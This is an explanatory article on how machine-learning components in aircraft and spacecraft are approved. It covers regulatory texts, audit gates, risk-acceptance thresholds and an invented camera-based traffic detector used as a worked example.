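# Approving machine-learning components in aviation and space: gates, escalation, exceptions and records

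## What is being approved when a machine-learning component flies?

A machine-learning component is a part of an aircraft or spacecraft whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data. It includes the ordinary software and hardware that run the model. Examples are a camera system that spots other aircraft and a cockpit alert that works out during the approach whether the aircraft can stop on the runway. Someone with the authority to approve such a component must do so before it flies, and again when it changes. An approval gate is a point at which work or operation may not proceed without that approval. A decision record is the account kept of each decision, with its evidence, scope and signatories.

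Aviation authorities have approved conventional software in this way for decades. Parts of the method suit machine learning poorly, and as of December 2026 most of the rules regulators have written for it are still drafts. For now, approvals rely mostly on the older software and safety rules.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Engineers write conventional software from requirements, and a reviewer can trace each line of code back to the requirement it serves and forward to the test that checks it. This method assumes that the designer can explain every aspect of the design. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* starts from the problem that such explanations are hard to give for a system that learned its function through training.

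The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes supervised learning, the most common kind of training, in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024). Developers collect examples, such as images of the sky, and label each with the right answer, such as the position of every aircraft. A cost function measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. Engineers do not choose the individual parameters, and none of them corresponds to a requirement.

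Two teams could therefore train detectors with identical code on different images and find that they fail in different cases. If the training images contain few gliders, the detector may miss gliders, and inspecting the source code will not reveal this. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific regulators in a paper that, in general, nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process that produced it.

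EASA's approach in Issue 02 is "learning assurance", which extends the existing discipline for software. The applicant must show with adequate confidence that its staff have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must also meet its requirements, perform on data not used in training (generalisation) and tolerate unusual or disturbed inputs (robustness). The authority therefore approves a package made up of the model, the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs, the hardware, and the evidence about data and training. A baseline is an identified, approved set of versions of these items that changes only through formal change control.

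The bundle is also limited to an operational design domain, the conditions under which the component should work and for which the applicant has shown its performance. EASA uses this term only for the machine-learning part and uses "operational domain" for the whole system around it. Outside the operational design domain, the test results are little evidence of how well the component will perform, even if its outputs still look plausible.

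Most current proposals concern frozen models, whose parameters do not change in operation. The FAA calls these "learned" and contrasts them with "learning" systems, which keep adapting during use and so are not under the designer's direct control. In Halldale's aviation-training article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says its current proposal does not permit learning during certified operations. Developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change.

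Pilots and regulators disagree about how much an approver must understand of a model's inner workings. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can follow their inputs, processing and decisions. EASA also asks for explanations suited to engineers, investigators and crews, but it concedes in Issue 02 that opening the black box may not always be possible, and it provides for extra safeguards against the remaining risk. An authority that follows EASA can therefore approve a model that no one fully understands if the tests, the boundary and the safeguards are good enough, but the pilots' association would not accept that approval.

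### An invented example: the traffic detector TD-2.3

The later steps use an invented example, a camera-based traffic detector that shows pilots nearby aircraft and leaves every manoeuvre to them. Its model is frozen, and its approved baseline is called TD-2.3. An operator has fitted it to 40 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, for a yearly total of 120,000 flight hours. An encounter is any occasion, within the operational design domain, when another aircraft comes close enough that the detector should report it. The example assumes that TD-2.3 misses 1% of encounters.

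The expected number of misses a year depends on traffic. With *r* encounters per flight hour, it is 0.01 × 120,000 × *r*, or 1,200*r*. One encounter every hour would give 1,200 misses, and one every ten hours would give 120. Very few of these would end in a collision, because crews look out of the window, controllers keep aircraft apart and most aircraft carry transponders. The risk that remains after all such measures is the residual risk. Someone with the authority to accept that risk has to decide whether to operate with it, and this decision is called a risk acceptance.

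The 1% is also an average over conditions. Suppose that in 90% of encounters the light is good and the detector misses 0.5%, while in the other 10% the camera faces a low sun and the detector misses 5.5%. The average is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%. If the operator then moves the fleet to winter routes where a third of encounters face a low sun, the average rises to about 2.2%, even though the model's parameters and the code are unchanged. An approval tied only to the software version would not account for this change, so the approval has to state the conditions as well, and someone has to keep monitoring the figures in service.

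### Who answers for what

The regulator, such as EASA or the FAA, sets the requirements, judges the evidence and issues the certificate. Responsibility for the design stays with the design organisation, the company that develops the component or integrates it into the aircraft and holds the approval to do so. The FAA's roadmap includes a principle headed "Avoid Personification", under which an AI system cannot be a copilot and is not accountable for anything. The agency argues that as automation takes over tasks from people, responsibility moves from the system's human operator to its designer.

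The operator, usually an airline, answers for flying within the approved limits, keeping the approved version installed, training its crews and reporting what goes wrong. How much remains with the crew depends on the authority that the designers have given the system. EASA sorts applications into three levels for this purpose:

- Level 1 systems assist. The human takes every decision that the system supports and carries out every action.
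- Level 2 systems can select and carry out actions themselves, under the full oversight of a human who can override them and remains accountable.
- Level 3 systems have full authority to decide and act, with a human monitoring remotely or with no human involved.

EASA considers the current division of accountability unaffected at Levels 1 and 2 but left the question open for Level 3. TD-2.3 is in Level 1.

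Armed forces generally approve their own aircraft through a military airworthiness authority, which takes the civil regulator's place and often sits inside the same ministry or service that buys and flies the fleet. A space agency's mission has no equivalent of an airliner's type certificate. The programme that builds the spacecraft also runs the approvals and carries the risk, under the agency's own rules. In both settings, the people who want the flight and the people who judge it work close together, which makes independent safety staff more important. These staff review the evidence and report independently of the programme manager. Civil design organisations also have such staff, who check the company's showing of compliance before the regulator relies on it.

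### Which texts bind in December 2026

The table draws on EASA's paper, Ryan's 10 September report on the status of rulemaking (*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026), and the *WG-114* page, where the European standards body EUROCAE lists its unfinished work.

| Text | Latest known step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | Entry into force 1 August 2024 | Binding; reaches aviation through Article 108 |
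| Existing certification rules, with special conditions | In use | Binding on the applicant |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Publication 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 | Proposal |
| EASA's second proposal, for individual aviation domains | Still to come in September 2026 | None yet |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Publication March 2024 | Non-binding guidance |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Publication 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August | Draft of non-binding guidance |
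| FAA roadmap, Version I | Publication 2024 | Plan; no requirements |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft; target date 31 December 2026 | Draft industry standard |

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to aircraft manufacturers indirectly. Chapter III, Section 2 contains its requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, so that the Commission must take that section into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI systems that serve as safety components. The practical requirements for manufacturers therefore have to come from aviation rules. EASA presents NPA 2025-07, a "notice of proposed amendment" with detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, as its response.

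The notice sets general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. EASA's second proposal will connect those standards to the rules of each domain. An EASA rulemaking document lists regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and drone airspace for amendment, along with all related certification specifications. Until EASA and the Commission finish both stages, an applicant cannot comply with the new framework in any legal sense. The Concept Paper is one step further from becoming law. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 to extend the guidance to Level 3 systems and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. EASA's consultation page lists it only as a proposal.

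Guidance can nevertheless gain regulatory force within a single project. When existing specifications do not cover a novel feature, the regulator writes a special condition, which the applicant must meet like any other requirement. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* is one such condition. It supplements two specifications for small aeroplanes, CS 23.2500 and CS 23.2510, and its advisory material includes the first issue of the Concept Paper. The other advisory documents are older: ARP4754A for developing aircraft systems, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. EASA can also bring the Concept Paper into a project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and the applicant settle one certification question. EASA warns in its disclaimer that following the paper does not guarantee approval.

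The FAA has taken a more conservative approach. Its first principle is to use existing requirements and methods except where they prove inadequate. The core rules for aircraft systems already require any system to perform its intended function and introduce no unacceptable hazard, whatever technology it uses. Designers must work out with the agency, project by project, how to show this for a trained model. The FAA concedes that uncertainty about acceptable methods makes it harder to bring products to market. It planned to update the roadmap periodically. By June 2025 it was also working alongside EASA on the certification of a real traffic detector.

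Industry hopes to supply the missing method with ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard of EUROCAE and the US-based SAE for systems that contain machine learning. Its supporting material, worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning have a target date of 30 June 2027, so even if the main text is published on time, applicants will be without these documents for six months. The finished standard would not be binding by itself. Regulators must first recognise it as an acceptable means of compliance, and even then an applicant may normally propose another.

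### The limit on criticality

An assurance level specifies how rigorously an item must be developed, based on how severe the consequences of a failure would be. For airborne items, the scale runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor), to E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

In Issue 02, EASA announced that it would initially accept only applications whose machine-learning parts contain no items at level A or B, because operational experience was limited and there was not yet an agreed way to show compliance with some of the most demanding objectives. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled training data, the highest level it would accept was D. Conventional practice sometimes lets a designer assign a lower level to an item because an independent item backs it up, but EASA ruled this out inside a machine-learning part.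 The general limit allows advisory equipment such as TD-2.3, which can be taken as level C, but excludes a trained model whose failure could by itself bring down an aircraft.

Later drafts still limit criticality, though the exact limit is less clear. EASA told Halldale that the NPA framework "initially" restricts criticality. The fullest public summary of Proposed Issue 03 is a personal blog post on its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). According to the post, EASA would allow the required assurance level to drop by one for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. An EASA governance board would judge each case, no reduction would apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and there would still be a minimum level. If the post is right, EASA is loosening Issue 02, which gave a system no credit for the accidents it might prevent. Neither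 account settles whether levels A and B remain closed outright, so an applicant in December 2026 would be prudent to assume that they do.

### The first certifications

Machine learning had shaped avionics before any of these texts existed. The FAA notes that the collision-avoidance standard ACAS X uses weighted risk models that its developers produced with machine learning, whereas the older TCAS relied on hand-designed scenarios. Certifying a neural network that runs on board is more recent, and Brazil's regulator appears to have been the first to do it.

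On 29 December 2025 ANAC, the Brazilian civil aviation agency, announced a special condition for AI in aircraft in connection with Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROAAS), which warns pilots when the aircraft may not stop within the available runway. ANAC classes the system as Level 1 and says that Embraer used frozen multi-layer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, because they calculate quickly with little memory. According to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026), EASA approved the system for the E-Jet E2 family in July 2026, after ANAC had certified it earlier that year. Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) confirms the European approval. Both articles mention algorithms but not neural networks, so the inference that EASA has certified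 a machine-learning system also depends on ANAC's description. The inference is probably correct, since the product is the same.

The runway alert is also a comparatively easy case because it uses only a few measured quantities, which Le Journal de l'Aviation lists as speed, mass, flap setting, braking capacity and runway condition. Engineers can test combinations of these inputs fairly densely. A camera image contains far more values, and there is no natural limit to the variety of skies, backgrounds and aircraft it might show.

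The real product closest to TD-2.3 is Daedalean's camera-based traffic detector, which has separate versions for aeroplanes and helicopters. AIN (2025) reported in June 2025 that the FAA and EASA were reviewing both versions concurrently at level C, which is within EASA's limit. The regulators had completed two of four "stage of involvement" audits, which are scheduled inspections of a development project, and the trade press expected certification by the end of 2025. Bas Gouverneur, Daedalean's chief executive, told AOPA, the US pilots' association, that the project was the first to begin a practical test of the new concepts. He thought the detector would probably be the world's first safety-critical civil aviation product based on machine learning. AOPA added that, at the time of writing, no regulator had certified any safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation. In *EASA Closes In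 On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois had expected runway alerts to come first and traffic detection second, and on the public record the runway alert did come first.

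## At which points must someone approve the component, and who signs?

The two audits that Daedalean had completed by June 2025 are part of a longer civil approval process. Before the audits, an applicant agrees with the regulator on how it will show that its product is safe. After them, it still needs approval to install the equipment in an aircraft. The table sets out the process.

| Gate | What the applicant submits | Who decides | What a refusal stops |
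|---|---|---|---|
| Certification plan | Description of the component, applicable rules, proposed methods of proof | Regulator's project team and specialists | Credit for work that follows an unagreed method |
| Planning audit | Plans for development, testing, version control and quality | Regulator's software specialists or their delegates | Credit for development under those plans |
| Development audit | Requirements, design, code and the links between them | Regulator's software specialists or their delegates | Acceptance of the design as a basis for testing |
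| Verification audit | Test cases, procedures, results and coverage | Regulator's software specialists or their delegates | Credit for the tests |
| Final audit | Complete records for the finished version | Regulator's software specialists or their delegates | Approval of the software |
| Installation approval | Safety assessment, ground and flight tests, statement of compliance | FAA, EASA or another national authority | Use of the equipment in service |

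After an early refusal, a company can still write code or train models at its own expense, but the regulator does not count the results, and the company may have to repeat the work. Only the last gate directly keeps the component out of service.

### Agreeing on the method first

EASA advised Asia-Pacific authorities to ask for basic facts before discussing approval routes in detail: the intended function, the operating limits, the human role, the data sources, the validation evidence and the plan for monitoring in service. It also recommended early, non-binding technical talks to avoid surprises late in certification.

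The certification plan then lists the applicable requirements and a method of proof for each. If existing guidance has no accepted method for a trained model, EASA uses a Certification Review Item. The FAA's counterpart is the issue paper, which records the question, the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and the conclusion.

Collins Aerospace took its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests good cruising altitudes to the pilot, through the issue-paper process after replacing a computationally heavy algorithm with a compact neural network. It chose this function as a trial because the pilot remains in the loop and the assurance level is only D. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), by industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the case. Collins sent the FAA a white paper on the network's design and operational design domain,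 the training data and procedure, and the test results. The two sides agreed on a method of compliance, and the FAA recorded it in an approved issue paper that covers several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. The requirements were not relaxed for the network, even though it was only a small part of a larger system.

The three engineers, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that existing processes can certify novel machine-learning algorithms. The issue paper supports only the narrower conclusion that the FAA accepted a way to prove compliance. Carrying out the proof is a separate step.

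Such an agreement also does little for other applicants if they cannot read it. Bezzecchi and colleagues want both regulators to publish more detailed papers for common uses of AI. In February 2026, four members of the US House introduced the *Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act* (2026), which would require the FAA to set criteria for when a question warrants an issue paper and to name the roles responsible for that decision. The FAA would also have to publish expected response times, which would not be enforceable in court, and turn stable issue papers into general policy.

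### The four software audits

An older FAA order, *Software Approval Guidelines*, set out the four audits and listed the data that should be available at each. In 2017 the FAA deleted part of the chapter on these audits to allow flexibility in conducting the reviews, and it later replaced the order with Order 8110.49A. The four stages are still used in practice, as Daedalean's project shows, but an applicant cannot assume that every project will have four audits of equal depth.

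At the planning audit, the regulator's specialists check whether the plans, if followed, would satisfy the software standard DO-178C. EASA expects the plans for a trained model to include a learning assurance plan, with a proposed means of meeting each objective. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets these objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them. The planning audit is therefore more important than usual for a trained model.

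At the development audit, reviewers pick requirements and trace them through the design into the code. With TD-2.3, they could do this for the software that prepares the camera image and draws the warning, but they could not trace requirements into the model's parameters. For those, they have to rely on the records of data and training.

The verification audit can take place before all testing is finished. *SOI #3*, a guide from the verification-tool supplier Rapita Systems, advises holding it once there are examples of every kind of test evidence to review. Structural coverage, a familiar kind, gives reviewers almost no information about a neural network. It measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, and a low figure normally reveals untested branches. But every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage,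 as Bezzecchi and colleagues note.

The final audit reviews the findings from the earlier audits. According to Rapita Systems' *SOI #4*, the applicant must have resolved those findings to the authority's satisfaction, and the records must describe a complete and consistent design baseline. Known defects can remain if the applicant declares and justifies them.

### What a trained model adds to the evidence

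EASA's learning assurance adds a second development cycle to the conventional one. Engineers usually draw the conventional cycle as a V, with requirements and design down one side and testing up the other. Data, training and model verification form a second V, and EASA calls the combination the W-shaped process. The data and training records fit most naturally into the development audit, and the test results into the verification audit, although EASA does not sort its objectives by audit.

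EASA first asks the applicant to trace every data set to its source and show that each operation on it is reproducible. The applicant must also show that the data cover the operational design domain, for example by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the examples in each. If TD-2.3's engineers split six conditions, such as sun angle, distance and haze, into five bands each, they would get 5⁶ = 15,625 boxes, many of them nearly empty. These boxes would still leave out the background of the image. EASA accepts that nobody can codify every possible background and expects expert judgement to cover much of what is left out.

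The applicant then divides the data into three sets. Engineers fit the model on the training set and compare candidate versions on the validation set. They keep the test set for verification, and for safety-related uses it must share no data point with the other two. During training they record how the error falls, and they must show that the process is reproducible.

The most demanding objective concerns generalisation, for which EASA asks for a quantified bound. If *G* is the gap between the error in development and the error in operation, the applicant should show that *G* is smaller than some tolerance ε with probability above 1 − δ. One classical bound from statistical learning theory is

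*G* < √[(*d* · ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*]

where *n* is the number of training examples and *d*, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of models is. Take a family with *d* = 1 million, ten million independent training images and δ = 0.05. The bound comes to about 0.55, a gap of 55 percentage points, which is useless for a detector that should miss 1% of encounters. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks.

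A large test set gives a better answer, because its statistics do not depend on the model's complexity. If TD-2.3 missed 100 of 10,000 independent and representative test encounters, the 95% interval for its true miss rate would be roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. The weak point is the assumption that the encounters are representative, which depends on the earlier work on data.

EASA also requires more than good average performance. The applicant must test the model's stability under small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and its robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog. The robustness tests also include inputs from outside the operational design domain and inputs designed to make the model fail.

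These steps apply to the model on the developer's computers, but the aircraft carries a converted copy on different hardware, perhaps with simpler arithmetic to save memory. The applicant must repeat the performance evaluation on the converted model with the test set, explain any differences and assess how the two platforms differ. If an optimisation changes the model's behaviour, the applicant must address that optimisation in the learning process and verify the model again. EASA says that existing hardware guidance does not cover some features of graphics processors. The FAA (2017) warned its staff that an applicant who departs from the hardware standard DO-254 may need further guidance, such as an issue paper.

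Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about how much the draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed product. In meetings with industry, FAA staff have said they expect applicants to set requirements for certain characteristics and prove that the finished system meets them. These characteristics include expected error, statistical confidence in that error, sensitivity to small changes in input and completeness of the data. A good test campaign is useful to both regulators, but an applicant in both markets should prepare for different questions from each.

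The standard that might reconcile them is about six months late. In August 2025 the joint committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first SAE ballot and aiming to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The 2025 draft covered only supervised models that do not adapt in operation, up to level C.

### From approved equipment to an approved aircraft

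A finished detector can be approved as equipment, in the US through a technical standard order authorisation, but this approval does not allow anyone to fly with it. The installer must also show that it works in a particular aircraft type, with that type's camera position, vibration, power supply and displays. For a modification such as TD-2.3, this normally requires a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design.

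The two most important signatures are the applicant's, on a statement that it has complied with the applicable requirements, and the authority's, on the certificate. There are also many lesser signatures, because regulators delegate much of the checking to authorised engineers and organisations. A bill in Congress would require the FAA to publish criteria separating routine findings from safety-critical ones. It would also require a management review when the agency chooses not to delegate routine work.

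### Space missions

NASA reviews software as part of the whole mission at each gate. The preliminary design review assesses whether the design can meet the requirements at acceptable risk. The critical design review assesses whether the design is mature enough to build and test. Near the end, the operational readiness review covers the people, procedures and ground systems as well as the spacecraft. The flight readiness review then determines whether the vehicle is ready to fly.

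The NASA Software Engineering Handbook gives entrance criteria, materials and exit criteria for these reviews. Before a review, the team must complete the activities and products in the entrance criteria. Reviewers usually get the materials a couple of weeks before the review, which stays open until the team has completed the decisions and actions in the exit criteria. The review board mostly advises. At separate "key decision points", a senior NASA official decides whether the project may enter its next phase, so a refusal can hold back construction or a launch.

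Under NASA's software rules, NPR 7150.2, the amount of evidence required depends on the software's class, which is based on how the software is used. Class A is for software in human-rated space systems and Class B is mainly for uncrewed spacecraft, while lower classes cover mission support, research and office computing. An image classifier that helps scientists sort pictures on the ground could be in a low class, but the same network would move to Class B if it were used to choose a robotic lander's touchdown point. To get relief from a requirement, a project needs agreement from technical authorities outside its chain of command.

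European projects under the ECSS standards also have preliminary and critical design reviews, followed by separate reviews for qualification and acceptance. Qualification shows that the design meets its requirements, and acceptance shows that the delivered item matches the qualified design. For a trained model, the qualification review would examine the data, training and test evidence, and the acceptance review would confirm that the delivered file is the model that passed. The customer, often the European Space Agency, decides. The ECSS machine-learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, offers guidance on developing and qualifying such components, but guidance in an ECSS handbook is binding only if the customer writes it into the contract.

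### Experimental flight: the X-62A

Approvals for the US Air Force's X-62A had to accommodate much faster software changes. The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and learned controllers have flown it in mock dogfights. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight.

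The aircraft itself provided much of the protection. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the learned controller and fly conventionally, and the aircraft's simulation system automatically hands control back when the aircraft exceeds set limits. In Air Force flight testing generally, a safety board reviews the hazards of a test plan and a commander approves it. When hard limits and a pilot contain the controller, that approval can cover a range of flying and a procedure for changing the software. Engineers can then clear each new version within that range through simulation and ground checks. This method suits a test range with cleared airspace and trained crews, but it gives much less support for putting the same controller into an airliner.

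### Approving a plan that a model wrote

Mission control teams can use a model without approving it for flight. For example, if a generative model on Earth drafts tomorrow's route for a Mars rover, engineers can run the route through a simulator, compare it with terrain maps and reject it before anyone transmits a command. They approve only that day's route, whereas an approval of the model would have to cover every route it might draft.

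Checking outputs makes it possible to use a fairly unreliable model. If 5% of the model's drafts were dangerous and the checks caught 99% of those, 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of all drafts, or one in 2,000, would be dangerous and still get through. This calculation holds only if the checks are that good at catching the errors the model actually makes. If the model and the simulator use the same faulty terrain map, both may miss the same rock. Checking also takes time, which a rover team has and a pilot in traffic does not. Nobody can review each TD-2.3 output before the crew sees it, so the approval has to cover the model itself.

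### Do the gates suit frequent retraining?

Software companies often retrain models every few weeks, while an aviation approval can take years. One objection to these gates is that they suit slow releases and would leave aircraft flying with outdated models. The rules offer little flexibility, since every improvement to a frozen model must be released as a new version. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that even when the model is unchanged, a change to the onboard computer or the development environment requires an analysis of which objectives the applicant must reassess.

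Some in industry argue that a frozen model needs no special treatment. SAE International and EUROCAE treated a deployed model like any other software, which either works correctly and passes qualification, perhaps with some known problems on file, or fails. AIA, the US aerospace manufacturers' association, wants regulators to judge the component's role in the system instead of regulating the model, and to set no higher safety requirements than for conventional equipment with the same risk. A contributor to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* saw no need to "reinvent assurance", since engineers verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety. However, the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning warns that safety "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

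The industry position is reasonable about the safety target, but a retrained model can still need extensive retesting. Retraining can change the model's response to any input, whereas a conventional software fix may change only a few lines, and engineers can often retest only what those lines affect.

EASA warns that engineers who go back to the data or training after a disappointing test may invalidate the test set and need a new one. Suppose a team produces 20 versions of TD-2.3, each with a true miss rate of 1%, and keeps whichever does best on the same 10,000 encounters. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the chosen version will show a miss rate of about 0.8% on average, although it is no better than the others.

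Fresh test data may therefore limit the pace of releases more than paperwork does. Monthly releases with 10,000 new test encounters each would need 120,000 encounters a year. TD-2.3's fleet would supply that many only if it had one encounter per flight hour and the operator recorded and labelled them all. At one encounter every ten hours, it would supply 12,000, enough for one release a year. Dedicated flights and synthetic images could add more, though EASA prefers the test set to come from real data.

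Another reply is to approve the protection around the model and let the model change more freely inside it, much as on the X-62A. In run-time assurance, a simpler monitor checks the system during operation and switches to a safe fallback when the system reaches a limit. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, assesses this technique but still calls for new standards and certification processes specific to AI. Run-time assurance works best for a controller, because a monitor can measure altitude, speed and load without information about how the controller selects manoeuvres. A traffic detector is harder to protect because the monitor would have to detect any glider that TD-2.3 missed, and a glider without a transponder may be invisible to every other sensor on board.

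*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a conference paper from the University of the Witwatersrand, also proposes spreading assurance over the component's whole life. Monitoring in service could show sooner that a model needs replacing. The replacement would still need its own evidence before it flew, so a detector like TD-2.3 would probably have a few well-tested releases instead of frequent updates.

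## When must a decision go to a higher authority?

An escalation threshold is a condition, set in advance, that moves a decision to a higher authority. Before or at approval, the condition may be the risk of an accident, the size of a change or an objection from someone on the project. For example, a company's own engineers can sign off on some changes to a detector, but a dangerous hazard may need sign-off from an armed service's top procurement official.

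### Risk and rank in the US military

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, is the military's standard method for managing hazards. Engineers first assign each hazard a severity category, based on injury, environmental damage or financial loss:

- Catastrophic: a death, permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- Critical: permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
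- Marginal: an injury that costs at least one working day, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: a lesser injury or loss.

They then estimate how likely the accident is over the life of one aircraft. The two judgements together give the risk level. The figures in the first column are the standard's examples, and a programme must document whatever figures it uses.

| Probability over one aircraft's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
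|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is only for hazards that no longer exist. Warnings and training can never bring a hazard down to it.

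The risk level determines who may accept the risk. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the programme manager accepts medium and low risks. Serious risks go to someone at the level of the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes. High risks go to the component acquisition executive (the senior procurement official of a service or agency) or to that official's counterpart for the whole department. For serious and high risks, a user representative in a position equivalent to that of the person accepting the risk must also formally agree beforehand.

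A risk must be accepted before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. This applies to test flights as well as entry into service, and one system may need several acceptances for different events. The rank required to accept a risk can also vary locally. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, lets the centre's commander accept high risks without consulting anyone outside the centre. The safety offices above the centre receive notice within five working days of the acceptance.

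These rules are still current, although some titles have changed. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists Change 1 of September 2023 as the active version of MIL-STD-882E. The renamed Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, shows no later change to DoDI 5000.88. The Air Force has called its programme executive officers "portfolio acquisition executives" since 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *New Defense Acquisition Memorandums Address Industrial Base Reform, Cost Transparency*. Green said in a 2023 presentation that MIL-STD-882E had no guidance on AI or machine learning. A joint working group is reviewing the standard, according to DeLuca (2024).

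### Software with no known failure rate

The matrix requires a probability. Engineers can often estimate one for a pump from the record of similar pumps, but the Department of Defense considers this unworkable for a single software function, because software is usually specific to its application and has no comparable history. For software, the standard therefore combines severity with the software's degree of control to produce a criticality index, which sets the minimum analysis and testing. The table gives the requirements for software that could contribute to a catastrophic accident.

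| Control category | What the software does | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility of planned detection and safe intervention | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | Same as category 1 |
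| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | Same, without code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety information | None |

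Autonomous software with no independent safeguard deserves more scrutiny, even when its failure rate is unknown. Suppose a function makes a dangerous error with probability *p*. If an independent safeguard catches 99% of those errors, the probability of an accident is 0.01*p*. Without the safeguard it is *p*, a hundred times higher whatever the value of *p*.

TD-2.3 only displays information, yet its category is debatable. Category 3 is reasonable if the crew's lookout, air traffic control and transponders all serve as independent safeguards. But if a glider has no transponder and is in airspace where controllers do not separate traffic, the lookout is the only safeguard. If the crew also has just seconds to react, category 2 is more accurate. EASA's Level 1 covers both cases because it includes any system that only assists.

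The choice of category can also lead to escalation. If a programme omits some of the required work, it must record the software's contribution as high risk for index 1 (categories 1 and 2 in the table) or serious risk for index 2 (category 3). The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment for the higher authority to accept.

It is unclear when the code analysis of a neural network is complete, because the code gives little sign of which aircraft the network will miss. A lenient programme could accept a line-by-line review, while a strict one would record a high risk and refer it to a higher authority. The strict reading seems better, since the analysis is supposed to provide confidence in the function.

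### A retrained detector in three risk classes

Suppose an air force has fitted TD-2.3 to 40 transport aircraft, and the developer retrains the model with images from several new airports. The code does not change, and the miss rate in tests is still 1%. The hazard is a collision with an aircraft that the detector failed to report, and its severity is catastrophic.

If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 20 years, with one encounter every ten hours, it will have 6,000 encounters and 60 misses. The probability of a collision over its life is then about 60*q*, where *q* is the chance that a miss ends in a collision.

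| Assumed *q* | Lifetime probability per aircraft | Category | Risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00006% | Improbable | Medium | Programme manager |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.006% | Remote | Serious | Programme executive officer |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | Occasional | High | Component acquisition executive |

The same retraining can therefore go to any of three officials. Testing the model is not enough to determine which one, because *q* depends on the crew, the controllers and the traffic around the airport. Even if retraining halved the miss rate, all three rows would keep their category. Even with an improved model, flying to busier airports could raise *q* enough to move the decision up a level. If the new estimate puts the hazard in a higher risk level, the appropriate authority must accept the risk again.

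The answer also depends on whether the programme counts one aircraft or the fleet. At *q* = 1 in 1 million, the chance of a collision somewhere in the fleet is about 40 × 0.006% = 0.24%. Applying the same numerical bands to that total would make the risk high. According to a 2005 presentation at NDIA, a US defence-industry association, the numbers in the edition before MIL-STD-882E were for an individual item, while the edition before that did not specify. MIL-STD-882E has verbal descriptions for both a single item and a fleet, so a risk assessment needs to state which it uses.

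### Scores just below the line

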